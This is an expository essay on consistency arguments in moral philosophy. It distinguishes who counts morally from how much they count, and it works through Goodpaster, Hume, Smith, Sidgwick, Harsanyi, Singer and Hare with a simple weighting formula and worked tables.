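# Consistency arguments and moral concern: who is included and how much they count

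## Who counts and how much they count

A consistency argument in ethics is an argument that someone who already has a concern for some beings should extend it to others that are alike in the relevant respects. People use such arguments about foreigners, animals and future generations, including in everyday conversation. For example, a woman who loves dogs gives money to a shelter, would never eat a dog, and cannot watch footage of one in pain. She also eats bacon, and a friend asks her why she cares about dogs and not pigs.

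The friend has a fair case on the facts. Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* (2018), sorts animals by their psychological capacities and places dogs, pigs and parrots among the highly intelligent ones, though he offers the list only as an illustration. The woman might reply that her own dog knows her and no pig does. That would explain why she would rescue her own dog first, but not her concern for the dogs at the shelter, which are strangers too. If she finds no better reply, she might start to care about pigs, or decide that she has cared too much about dogs. She might also agree that pigs matter but keep eating bacon, because she likes bacon more than she minds about pigs. She would then have accepted that pigs count, but not settled how much they count compared with dogs or with her enjoyment of bacon.

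Stripped down, the friend's argument runs:

1. You respond in a certain way to A.
2. There is no relevant difference between A and B, meaning no difference that would justify treating them differently.
3. So you should respond in the same way to B.

The step to the conclusion depends on universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgment about one case hold for every case with the same relevant features. If the woman thinks it is wrong to kick a dog purely because the kick hurts, she has to think it is wrong to kick anything else that would be hurt as much.

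The best-known consistency argument on behalf of animals, called the argument from marginal cases, is that any trait people use to exclude animals from moral protection also excludes some humans. For example, newborn babies can't reason, so anyone who excludes animals for lacking that ability must either stop protecting babies or find another trait.

Many philosophers handle clashes like these by looking for reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. She might reject the principle that only beings who can reason count morally because she is sure that babies count, or she might stop believing that eating bacon is acceptable because it conflicts with a well-supported principle.

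The friend is trying to change a moral sentiment, which is a standing disposition to care about how others fare, such as compassion. Moral patients are beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. A sentiment's domain is the set of beings to whom it gives any weight. For the woman at the start of the conversation, the domain of her compassion includes dogs but not pigs.

### Considerability and significance

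Kenneth Goodpaster, in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), distinguished moral considerability from moral significance, and philosophers still use these terms. He was looking for a criterion of considerability, which specifies what a being must be like for every rational moral agent to owe it some consideration. A criterion of significance governs comparative judgments of weight when the claims of several beings conflict. In his example, whether a tree deserves any consideration is a separate question from whether trees deserve more or less of it than dogs, or dogs than human persons. He saw no reason to expect one criterion to answer both questions.

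Separating what counts from how much it counts mattered to Goodpaster because his criterion was so broad. He argued that being alive is both necessary and sufficient for moral considerability, which includes every tree and weed. That claim is less alarming when it leaves open how much a weed counts. Goodpaster set aside questions of priority for the sake of clarity, but granted that any ethics people could act on would have to return to them.

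He also restated the question of considerability in the terms of R. M. Hare, the British philosopher who based his ethics on universalizability: "what is the scope of the variable over which universalization is to range?" A moral rule can be written as "for every x, if x is a such-and-such, do not cause x needless pain." Universalizing supplies the words "for every x" but does not determine what replaces "such-and-such". A rule about all rational persons is universal, and so is a rule about all creatures that can suffer, or about all dogs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes form from scope when it describes a widely shared view on which ethical principles are "universal in form and cosmopolitan in scope", where "cosmopolitan" means that they hold for all humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* likewise treats impartiality in the broadest sense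 as a formal notion, and specifically moral impartiality as a substantive and disputed one.

Consistency alone does not settle even the question of who counts. Universalizability does not by itself commit the woman to extending her concern from dogs to pigs. The argument also needs the second premise, which is a substantive claim about which differences are relevant. If she sincerely held that being a dog matters in itself, her rule would be odd, and she would owe the friend some defence of it, but it would not be inconsistent.

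Goodpaster also distinguished operative from regulative considerability. A being's considerability is operative for an agent if she is psychologically and causally able to acknowledge it thoroughly, and regulative if it is defensible regardless of her abilities. A person may owe regulative consideration to all living things but be able to give operative consideration to far fewer, because she has to eat and has limited attention. This limits what she can do, but it doesn't determine how hard she should try within that limit.

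Jeff Sebo observed in his 2019 review of Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* that philosophers have paid more attention to who counts than to how much they count. He thought this order made sense because, while people still deny that sentient beings matter for their own sake, it is important to establish first that they do. But we already face practical questions that depend on more than who counts. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) points out that we could know that every sentient animal deserves consideration and still not know whether eating meat is wrong, because we would also need to know whether animals have rights, or how to weigh their interests against everyone else's.

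### Width and depth

Outside academic philosophy, people usually picture moral concern as a moral circle, an image Peter Singer made famous in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Concern begins with family and tribe and spreads outward to the nation, to humanity and perhaps to all sentient life. Rafael Ruiz, in *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), objects that this picture is too coarse because it does not separate which beings have any moral standing from how much weight their interests get. He calls these the width and the depth of the circle.

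The moral circle shows who counts, and adding height to show how much they count turns it into a solid. Ruiz describes Singer's view as a "Moral Cylinder", with the same height throughout because comparable interests get the same weight whoever has them. Kagan's is a "Moral Cone", in which everyone inside counts but the weight decreases from the centre to the edge. Because a cylinder and a cone can have the same base, two people could agree on the full list of moral patients and still treat most of them very differently, which the circle alone would not show.

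The cone fits Kagan's view only loosely. Ruiz describes weight declining with distance from the person doing the caring, from ourselves and our families out to strangers and animals, so the cone is different for each person. Kagan ranks beings by their capacities, which would give the same ranking for everybody, and he expects all ordinary adult humans to share one status, whether they are relatives or strangers.

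Ruiz's distinction between who counts and how much they count helps explain the history of moral progress. Few societies ever treated women as having no moral standing at all, so he thinks the progress these societies made often consisted in giving more weight to people who already counted. Someone who looked only at who was included would miss this progress. He adds that people have sometimes given beings negative weight, such as swarms of insects or enemy soldiers, whose destruction they regarded as a positive good. Raising a being from negative weight to zero is already an improvement.

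### Relative weight and overall weight

Depth of moral concern needs to be divided into attitude and behaviour, as two characters in *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* show. John does not think animals' interests matter, but he is vegan because he believes cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Mary thinks animals' interests matter but changes nothing about how she lives. Only Mary has animals in her moral circle if we judge by attitude, and only John does if we judge by behaviour.

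The essay gives two possible explanations for Mary's inaction. She may find the changes too much effort, which is a question of overall weight, or how much the sentiment as a whole counts against the agent's other aims. Or she may think animals are a low priority compared with other altruistic causes, which is a question of relative weight, or how much one patient's interest counts against a similar interest of another patient. "Intensity", the general word for how strongly a sentiment counts, covers both.

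A formula keeps them apart. Suppose an agent is comparing courses of action, and write the value she places on one of them as

V = G + λ(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ)

- **V** is her overall valuation of the course of action. She picks the one with the highest V.
- **G** is how well it serves her other aims: her comfort, her projects, her ties to particular people.
- **n** is the number of beings whom the action could affect.
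- **u₁** is how much the action benefits or harms the first of those beings, u₂ the second, and so on, all in the same units.
- **w₁**, **w₂** and the rest are the relative weights. A being with a weight of zero is outside the domain.
- **λ** (the Greek letter lambda) is the overall weight. It sets how much the whole sum in brackets counts against G.

The u's and the w's are easy to confuse. Most people would save a human from death before a rabbit, but they need not give the human a higher w to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* makes this point. If death harms a human far more than it harms a rabbit, as Singer and the philosopher Jeff McMahan both hold on different grounds, then the difference between the u's explains the choice, and the two weights could be equal. The entry also keeps special relationships separate from moral status. A parent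 has one reason not to kill her child that every agent shares, and a second that comes from being the parent. In the formula, the shared reason belongs in the brackets and the parental one in G.

No choice of weights can make a sum like this reproduce the ban on killing one person to save several others, which is part of how the highest moral status is usually understood. If they are all equals, raising the weight of one person also raises the weights of the several. The sum also requires a fixed rate of exchange between the agent's own aims and the good of others. Mary Midgley denied that there is one in *Beasts versus the Biosphere?* (1992), writing that there is no clear, reductive way to settle clashes between our duties to others and the duties of our own development. The formula is best used to see which quantity an argument is about, rather than as a complete theory of how to act.

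For example, suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to each of 10 neighbours and a weight of 0 to each of 90 strangers. If λ is 1, she would give up one unit of her own good to bring one neighbour one unit of benefit, but would give up nothing for a stranger. Somebody then persuades her that there is no relevant difference between the neighbours and the strangers. (Any personal ties to the neighbours would belong in G and are set aside here.) Consistency now requires her to give all 100 people the same weight, but it does not determine what that weight should be.

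The table shows the most she would give up, in units of her own good, to provide one unit of benefit to each person named. She could remove the inconsistency by setting every figure to 1, which is levelling up, or raising the lower concern. She could also set every figure to 0, which is pure levelling down, or to 0.1, which raises her concern for the strangers a little and lowers her concern for the neighbours a lot. Any other common figure would also remove the inconsistency.

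| Weights | For one neighbour | For one stranger | For all 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: neighbours 1, strangers 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Everyone 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Everyone 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving everyone a weight of 1 multiplies her total concern by ten. A weight of 0.1 leaves the total unchanged but cuts each neighbour's share by 90%, and a weight of 0 eliminates her concern. All three weights are equally consistent, because with each she responds the same way to people when she sees no relevant difference between them. The three-line argument does pick out a weight of 1 if her original response to the neighbours is held fixed, but that response is a premise she can give up.

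Only the products of λ and the w's affect what the agent does, so giving everyone a weight of 0.1 with λ at 1 has the same effect as giving everyone a weight of 1 with λ at 0.1. The agent who levels up and the agent who spreads her concern thin both count each person the same as every other. They disagree about how much all these people together should count against the rest of an agent's life. The claim that there is "no relevant difference between neighbours and strangers" doesn't settle that disagreement, because it concerns only how those two groups compare. It is disputed whether a richer idea of consistency also constrains λ. Singer's principle of equal consideration, for instance, requires the agent to weigh her own interests equally with everyone else's, which leaves her much less room to set λ as she likes.

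The "intensity" of concern can mean concern per being or concern in total, and when the domain grows tenfold, at least one of them must change. If each neighbour keeps a weight of 1, the total rises from 10 to 100. Holding the total at 10 reduces each neighbour's weight to 0.1. The claim that consistency widens concern without strengthening it could therefore describe either of two agents. One gives everyone a weight of 1, so she cares about no neighbour more than before, though her moral obligations may now be ten times as great. The other gives everyone 0.1, and her neighbours have good reason to feel that her concern for them has weakened. The dog lover has the same choice. She can come to care about each pig as much as she does about each dog, or she can divide the concern she used to keep for dogs among all of them. She could also become consistent by cancelling her donation to the shelter.

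## The case that consistency settles only who counts

On one view of consistency arguments, the dog lover's friend can change only which beings she cares about. His argument may bring pigs into the domain of her compassion, and if she sees no relevant difference between pigs and dogs, it may also even out their relative weights. But it does not change λ, the overall weight of her compassion against her other aims. Some of the best support for this view comes from writers who would have disliked it.

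### Correcting the judgment and correcting the feeling

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that moral approval comes from sympathy, his word for the way one person's feelings pass to another. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he considered an objection to this view. We sympathize more with people near us than with people far away, and more with acquaintances than with strangers, yet we give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England". If approval came from sympathy, it ought to fade with distance too.

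Hume replied that we judge characters from "steady and general points of view" rather than from our own position. Our own position keeps changing, and if everyone judged only from their own, they would constantly contradict each other and could hardly hold a conversation. So we allow for our position, as we do when we see a beautiful face from twenty paces. It pleases us less than it would close up, but we don't call it less beautiful. Similarly, a master may feel more affection for a diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history. He doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if he knew both men equally well.

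This correction often changes only what we think and say. Hume wrote that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language, "where the sentiments are more stubborn and inalterable". We agree that reason requires impartial conduct, but "our passions do not readily follow the determination of our judgment". When we claim to blame a crime in ancient history as much as one committed nearby last week, we mean that the old crime would anger us as much if it were equally close. That can be true even if we feel almost nothing about it. Hume gives the example of a man who dislikes a house because it is inconvenient for its owner, but would refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

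Hume, in *Why Utility pleases*, a section of his later *Enquiry* into morals, compared virtue in a remote age to a fixed star. We may judge by reason that the star is as bright as the sun, but we get no light or heat from it. Virtue begins to move us when acquaintance with the people concerned, or an eloquent account of what they did, brings it nearer. On this picture, closeness and vividness strengthen sympathy, but finding that two cases are alike does not.

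A defender of the view can build on this by arguing that the pressure to be consistent comes from contradictions between judgments. Once the dog lover sincerely believes that a pig's pain is as bad as a dog's, her judgments no longer contradict each other. Her feelings still don't match her judgment, but Hume denied that this mismatch was a contradiction. He used the example of the man with the shilling to show that the same person can have wide sympathy and limited generosity.

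Hume still gave corrected judgments "a considerable influence" in the *Enquiry*, and in the *Treatise* he wrote that the interests of the people we are judging can counterbalance our own "even in practice". He also thought that nobody, however selfish, would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. But the walker loses nothing by stepping elsewhere, so the example shows only that λ is above zero. Hume allowed that the degree of these sentiments was open to dispute.

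Using Hume this way leaves a bigger gap. He was describing how people judge character and how their passions behave, which doesn't show that people are justified when their passions lag behind their judgment. A critic can accept everything he observed and still say that the man who keeps his shilling is failing to live up to his own judgment. Hume did offer some defence of the man in a note to the *Enquiry*, where he called it wise that private ties usually prevail over universal views, since our affections would otherwise be "dissipated and lost" for want of a limited object. But that defence rests on the good effects of caring most for people close to us, and it doesn't show what consistency permits.

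### Smith's earthquake

Adam Smith agreed with Hume that sympathy is weak at a distance. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he imagined a humane European hearing that an earthquake had destroyed China. The man would express sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps speculate about the effects on trade, and then return to his business or pleasure. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people, provided he had never seen them.

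Smith then asked whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answered that the world had never produced such a villain. He attributed this restraint to conscience, since he thought benevolence, a "feeble spark", was too weak to explain it. He pictured conscience as an impartial spectator inside us who reminds each of us that we are "but one of the multitude" and no better than anybody else. People who listen to it are moved by a love of what is honourable and a dread of deserving contempt, motives Smith considered stronger than the love of mankind.

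Whether this counts against Hume depends on what consistency is supposed to strengthen. If the claim is that impartial reflection leaves compassion as weak as it was, Smith agrees with Hume. But λ measures how much others count in what a person does, and here an impartial judgment seems to restrain the man. It even looks like a consistency judgment applied to himself, since he has to admit that he is no better than anyone else.

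The earthquake is weaker evidence for this than Smith supposed. If the man's concern grows in proportion to the number of victims, even very weak benevolence would make him give up his finger, because he only has to value each stranger's life at more than one hundred-millionth of it. His sound sleep does suggest that his concern doesn't grow this way, so Smith may still be right about what moves him. But we can learn almost nothing about how high his λ is from his refusal to sacrifice China.

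Smith had another case that doesn't depend on huge numbers. A poor man must not steal from a rich man, even if the poor man would gain far more than the rich man lost. Giving the two men equal weight (λ = 1) would not explain this prohibition, because the gain would still exceed the loss and the theft would be the better choice. A person who refuses to steal out of conscience is following a rule against harming people for one's own benefit, and can follow it without caring very much about the people it protects.

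Smith also thought we had no duty to make ourselves anxious about people whom we can "neither serve nor hurt", any more than about "the world in the moon". This would excuse many people in his time from worrying about China. It is less of an excuse for somebody who could send money to the victims, because he held that we feel the demands of conscience whenever the happiness of others "depends in any respect upon our conduct".

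Smith's answer therefore counts against anyone who thinks impartial judgments have no influence on conduct, which Hume never quite claimed. It is weaker evidence that their influence comes from consistency. A man with no love of honour and no fear of contempt could agree that he was one of the multitude and still sacrifice the rest of it. Smith would have called him a monster, but he gave no argument that the man would be contradicting himself. He thought we learn to control our feelings from being observed by other people, not from the "abstruse syllogisms of a quibbling dialectic".

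### Sidgwick's egoist

Hume and Smith were both discussing people who already have some concern for others. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked whether reasoning could lead an egoist, who takes his own greatest happiness as his ultimate end, to aim at everyone's happiness instead.

Sidgwick thought that whether consistency requires an egoist to value other people's happiness depends on how the egoist states his principle. Suppose he claims that his happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. Sidgwick can reply that, from that point of view, the egoist's happiness cannot matter more than the equal happiness of anybody else. If the egoist stands by his claim, he has to accept that other people's happiness is worth pursuing too.

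But suppose he claims only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Sidgwick saw "no opening for any line of reasoning" that would bring this man to adopt universal happiness as his end. He can satisfy universalizability by agreeing that everybody else ought to pursue their own happiness, even at his expense. A utilitarian could still tell him that kindness is usually in his own interest, since kind people tend to be liked and helped in return. That might improve his behaviour, but he would be treating other people's happiness as a means to his own.

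The consistent egoist escapes because the principle of treating like cases alike requires so little of him. In Sidgwick's version, it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A, merely because they are two different people. This only places the burden of proof on someone who treats others in ways he would complain about if they did the same to him. The egoist makes no such complaint. He may dislike it when others put themselves first, and may try to stop them, but he doesn't think they are wrong to do it.

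To reach utilitarianism, Sidgwick needed a separate axiom, which he called Rational Benevolence. It requires each person to give the good of any other individual as much weight as his own, except where that good is smaller or he is less sure of knowing or achieving it. This axiom does settle how much other people count. Sidgwick derived it from two claims. The first is that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. The second is that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally. The consistent egoist rejects the second claim, and he can do so without treating like cases differently.

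G. E. Moore, a former student of Sidgwick's, thought it absurd to call egoism rational. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he complained that Sidgwick never explained what it means for the egoist's happiness to be "for him all-important". If everything good is simply good, and never good for someone, then the careful egoist can't fall back on that claim. But he could reply that he is talking about what he has reason to do, and that people can have different reasons without any of them being confused. Moore's objection works only if we already accept his view of goodness, and the egoist doesn't have to.

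Sidgwick also saw a way to challenge the egoist. If a utilitarian has to explain why anyone should give up their own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, then an egoist should have to explain why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater one next year. The question is especially awkward for those who follow Hume in thinking that the self is only a series of connected feelings. Sidgwick chose not to press it, because common sense doesn't ask people to justify looking after themselves. Even if he had, the egoist could have restored consistency by levelling down, that is, by ceasing to care about his own future.

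Sidgwick was not an egoist, and he found Rational Benevolence as certain as any axiom of arithmetic. But he also held that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that it is irrational for a person to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. A person can always act on both convictions only if doing his duty is always in his interest. A God who rewarded duty would guarantee that, but Sidgwick could find no intuition as certain as his moral axioms that such a God exists or that duty is always adequately rewarded.

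Sidgwick was left with the dualism of practical reason, in which two principles both seem authoritative and nothing ranks one above the other. Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, asks why Sidgwick ended with only a dualism when he had examined three methods of ethics. The third method, intuitionism, relies on rules such as telling the truth and keeping promises. Sidgwick had concluded that these rules were subordinate to more basic principles and that the self-evident principles fitted within utilitarianism, so intuitionism did not form a third side in the conflict.

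When duty and self-interest conflict, Sidgwick wrote, practical reason "would cease to be a motive on either side", and the stronger of two groups of "non-rational impulses" would decide the matter. In the terms used here, the strength of a person's feelings would set λ. This is very close to what the defender of the view believes, although Sidgwick considered the conflict a fundamental contradiction in ethics, not permission for people to do as they liked. Somebody who accepted the axiom of Rational Benevolence but rejected Sidgwick's principle about self-interest would face no dualism and would have a definite answer about how much others count. But that answer would come from the axiom, which a person can reject while still treating like cases alike.

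### What the axioms leave open

Decision theorists use a more exact notion of consistency, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It applies to preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. There are four axioms in the usual presentation:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
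- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to one that is identical except that it might give her B instead.

An agent who satisfies all four axioms behaves as if she had given each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of fixed numbers assigned to outcomes satisfies the axioms.

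The axioms do not restrict λ. Whatever its value, ranking lotteries by expected V produces preferences that satisfy all four axioms. For example, suppose a gift reduces an agent's own good by 2 units and has a 50% chance of bringing a stranger 10 units, and she gives the stranger a relative weight of 1. The gift changes her expected V by 5λ − 2. If λ is 1, the change is 3, so she gives. If λ is 0.1, it is −1.5, so she keeps her money. Her preferences are still coherent if λ is zero and she cares about nobody else, or if λ is negative and she enjoys other people's suffering.

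Once we have fixed the units for G and for the u's, λ is a real fact about an agent's preferences, not an artefact of how we write the numbers down, and the axioms allow it to have any value. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that an agent's preferences determine her utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant without changing what she prefers. But doubling V doubles the terms for her own good and for the good of others together, so the trade-off between them stays the same.

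### Harsanyi's weights

The economist John Harsanyi got further by asking what the axioms imply about moral preferences. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he distinguished a person's subjective preferences from her ethical ones. Her subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, which will be selfish if she is. Her ethical preferences are those she has in the perhaps rare moments when she makes herself consider everyone's interests impartially and impersonally.

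Suppose Cara is forming ethical preferences about outcomes that affect Ann and Ben. All three people's preferences satisfy the axioms. Cara also accepts Pareto indifference, the condition that if Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is she. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem then implies that Cara must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Ben's. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but others have since proved the theorem in several ways.

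Two coin tosses are enough to show the core of the reasoning. The pair (10, 0) means an outcome with a utility of 10 for Ann and 0 for Ben.

1. On the first toss, heads gives (10, 0) and tails gives (0, 10).
2. On the second, heads gives (10, 10) and tails gives (0, 0).

Ann's expected utility is 5 on either toss, and so is Ben's, so both are indifferent between the tosses. Cara must therefore be indifferent too. Some egalitarians reject the theorem's assumptions because they would prefer the second toss, which is certain to leave Ann and Ben equal. If Cara assigns a value of zero to (0, 0), her value for (10, 10) must equal the sum of her values for (10, 0) and (0, 10). So if she values Ann's 10 units at 10a and Ben's at 10b, she must value both together at 10a + 10b, but the argument doesn't determine what a and b should be.

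A stronger Pareto condition requires Cara to prefer one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. This makes both weights positive, so Ann and Ben must each count for something. But Cara could satisfy it by giving Ann a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 0.001. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) says Harsanyi's weights "may be arbitrarily chosen". The result is a precise version of the claim that consistency settles who counts but not how much. Even so, we have to supply the list of who counts at the start, and the theorem works just as well for whoever remains if we leave out Ben or all the pigs.

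To get equal weights, we need a symmetry assumption. *Measure of Morality* adds the condition that swapping people's utilities doesn't change the ranking. Cara then has to be indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so a and b must be equal. We also need some way of comparing Ann's units with Ben's, because doubling all of Ben's numbers and halving his weight would leave every preference the same. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* can state the theorem as an unweighted sum because the weights can be absorbed into the choice of scales.

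Harsanyi's argument for equal weighting depends on a symmetry assumption, that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone, though he thought no further ethical assumption was needed. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, he argues that an observer who imagines these equal chances and chooses rationally under that uncertainty will maximize the average utility of everyone in the society. An observer who instead imagined a 90% chance of being Ann and a 10% chance of being Ben would satisfy the same axioms but give Ann nine times Ben's weight.

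Suppose Cara can bring about either X (10, 0) or Y (4, 4). The table shows which outcome she ranks higher under each of three choices of weights, and how much of her own good she would give up to get it instead of the other.

| Weights (Ann, Ben) | Value of X | Value of Y | Ranked higher | Most she gives up if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.1 | If λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10 | 8 | X | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
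| 1, 2 | 10 | 12 | Y | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 20 | 12 | X | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Harsanyi's symmetry assumption picks out the first row, but it doesn't determine which of the last three columns Cara should be in. Her ethical preferences describe what she would choose if she set aside her special interest in herself, while λ belongs to her subjective preferences, which include that interest. She could accept every step of Harsanyi's argument, agree that X is better, and still do nothing to bring it about. To rule this out, we would need a further argument that she has to act on her ethical preferences, perhaps one like R. M. Hare's argument that sincere moral judgments commit us to acting on them.

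### One exchange rate

Coherence still constrains how much others count, because λ has to stay the same from one choice to the next. Suppose a woman gives up 10 units of her own good on Monday to help a stranger. On Tuesday she refuses to give up 1 unit to provide another stranger with the same help. She sees no relevant difference between the strangers or the two situations, and she is no poorer or more tired on Tuesday. Monday's choice implies that the help is worth at least 10 units to her, while Tuesday's choice implies that it is worth at most 1.

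She has done badly by her own standards. If she had refused on Monday and paid on Tuesday, one stranger would still have received the help, and she would have been 9 units better off. She has no reason to prefer what she did, since she doesn't care which stranger gets helped. There are three ways for her to become coherent:

| | Units she gives up | Strangers helped |
|---|---|---|
| What she did: pay 10, refuse to pay 1 | 10 | 1 |
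| Help is worth less than 1: refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Help is worth between 1 and 10: pay only 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Help is worth more than 10: pay both | 11 | 2 |

Coherence rules out the first row, but it gives her no reason to choose one of the others. She may feel sure that she was right on Monday. Then she has to become more generous on days like Tuesday, and the demand for consistency will have strengthened her concern. But she could just as well decide that she was carried away on Monday and be less generous from now on.

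She can also deny that the cases are alike. Perhaps Monday's stranger was standing in front of her and Tuesday's was far away, and she cares about the difference. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this, because we can describe helping someone nearby and helping someone distant as different outcomes with different utilities. To show that she is incoherent, we first have to persuade her that distance is irrelevant, just as the dog lover's friend had to persuade her about dogs and pigs. Hume's fixed star suggests that many people will still feel the difference after they have agreed that it is irrelevant.

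The requirement also affects people unevenly. The woman who paid 10 is subject to it because her occasional generosity can be cited against her refusals. A man who would not give a shilling to anyone, near or far, already has a stable exchange rate. Someone could ask him to justify it, but not on the ground that his choices conflict.

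## The case that consistency also settles how much they count

A man who would never give money to anyone can have coherent preferences, but Peter Singer and R. M. Hare both thought he would become inconsistent if he tried to defend himself in moral terms. Singer argued from what it takes to justify conduct to other people, and Hare from the meaning of the word "ought". Both concluded that moral reasoning requires people to give equal weight to equal interests, whether their own or others'. If they were right, consistency settles how much each individual counts as well as who counts.

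### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) imagined a quarrel over nuts in a tribe. A woman claims that she may take nuts other people have gathered, but that nobody may take hers. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining the difference, but the others in her tribe can ask the woman for a reason, and it has to be one that they can all accept. She can't just say that she gains when she takes their nuts and loses when they take hers. She might say that she deserves more because she is a great warrior. That reason is at least impartial in form, since it gives the same share to anyone who fights as well, and she would lose her extra nuts if her skills declined.

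Singer's argument starts from this demand for reasons:

1. To justify her conduct to the group, a person has to give a reason that the whole group could accept.
2. "Because it is me" is not such a reason. From the ethical point of view, then, her interests count no more than the similar interests of other members.
3. "Because it is my group" is a reason of the same kind, so it cannot justify counting outsiders for less.
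4. She should therefore give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone her actions affect.

Singer called the conclusion the principle of equal consideration of interests. He saw that someone might stop after the second step, because people usually have to justify themselves only to their own group, which may do better by ignoring everyone else. He replied that reasoning is like an escalator, where a person who gets on intending to go a few metres may find it hard to get off before the end. Someone who rejects "it benefits me" as a justification but accepts "it benefits my society" is treating two similar reasons differently. Singer thought the same reasoning extends the principle beyond humans to every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

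Singer illustrated his account with the history of French inheritance law. France once confiscated any property that foreigners owned there when they died. The revolutionary National Assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code then limited this protection to foreigners whose own countries gave it to the French, and France dropped that limit in 1819. This history fits Singer's account, but it also fits the theory that sympathy spreads as communities grow and trade with each other. He accepted that theory as part of the explanation.

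It is harder to argue from impartiality to equal weight than from concern for the tribe to concern for the world. The warrior's rule is impartial but gives weak people's interests less weight. An egoist's rule that everybody should look after himself is also impartial, and so is an absolute ban on lying. Singer dealt with these rivals by asking what supports them. If someone merely prefers that everybody follow a rule, his preference should count no more than anyone else's. If he claims that the rule is true whatever anybody prefers, he has to explain what such truths could be and why they give reasons to people who don't care about them. Singer, following the philosopher J. L. Mackie, doubted that anyone could explain this. He concluded that equal consideration was the only rational basis left for ethics.

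Singer withdrew this argument in an afterword to the 2011 edition. It is a fact that a person's interests are one set among many, but the claim that they are no more important than other people's is a moral one, and it needs support as much as the ban on lying does. Singer had rejected the rival rules by casting doubt on moral truths, so he could no longer assert that this claim was true. He gave the example of someone who believes that it is always wrong to push a stranger to his death, even to save many lives, including his own. This person applies his rule to everyone and does not favour himself, yet he rejects the idea that we should satisfy as many preferences as possible.

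The first step already had a difficulty. Singer noted that customs can oppress women or the poor in ways that the victims often accept as proper. If so, a whole group can accept a reason that gives some of its members very little weight. Singer could reply that the victims ought not to accept it, but then he would be relying on a view about how much they count, which the argument was meant to establish.

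### Equal weight without equal treatment

The equality principle applies only to similar interests, so it does not require us to treat everyone alike. Singer thought that a mouse's pain counts as much as similar pain in a human. But he did not think that a mouse's life and a human's life have equal value, since a mouse has no interest in ideas, education or plans for the future.

Another of his examples shows how equal weights can lead to unequal treatment. A man has agreed to have dinner with three friends when his father phones to say that he is ill in bed. Suppose each friend would mind the man's absence by 2 units, he would lose 3 units of enjoyment by missing dinner, and his father would be disappointed by 10 units if he didn't visit. The losses from missing dinner add up to 9 units, so he should visit his father. He gives all five people the same weight, and his father gets the visit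 because he has more at stake than the other four combined. If his father would be disappointed by only 8 units, the man should go to dinner.

The son counts his own enjoyment at the same rate as everybody else's feelings, which sets λ at 1. Singer accepted what this implies for the rich. He wrote that a person who can relieve a famine abroad should keep giving until his and his family's sacrifices begin to match the benefits to the people he helps.

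But in 1981 Singer was asking which morality a group of reasoning people should choose, and he treated what it is rational for one person to do as a separate question. He did not claim that every individual would be irrational to do less. A person can agree that, seen objectively, his interests matter no more than a stranger's, and still put himself first. Singer used British blood donors, who are unpaid and never learn who receives their blood, to show that people do help strangers. He also reported that 94% of the population did not donate, and many of them could presumably follow the argument.

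Singer thought people act on the argument because they are uncomfortable with the gap between the principles they defend in public and what they actually do. Much older desires to look after oneself and one's family often outweigh this discomfort. On this point Singer was much closer to Hume than his principle suggests. The principle implies that λ should be 1, but a person's actual λ depends on how strongly they happen to dislike inconsistency.

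### The car and the bicycle

Hare wanted an argument that would also bear on how people act. He held that moral judgments are, as a matter of logic, both universalizable and prescriptive, and that because they are prescriptive, anyone who sincerely agrees that he ought to do something is committed to doing it if he can.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare combined these features in an example about debt. B is thinking of having A jailed for failing to repay him, but B owes money to C on the same terms. If B says that he ought to have A jailed, he has to accept that C ought to have him jailed too. He doesn't want that, so he can't sincerely accept it and has to give up his judgment about A. The argument would work even if C did not exist, because B could imagine himself in A's place.

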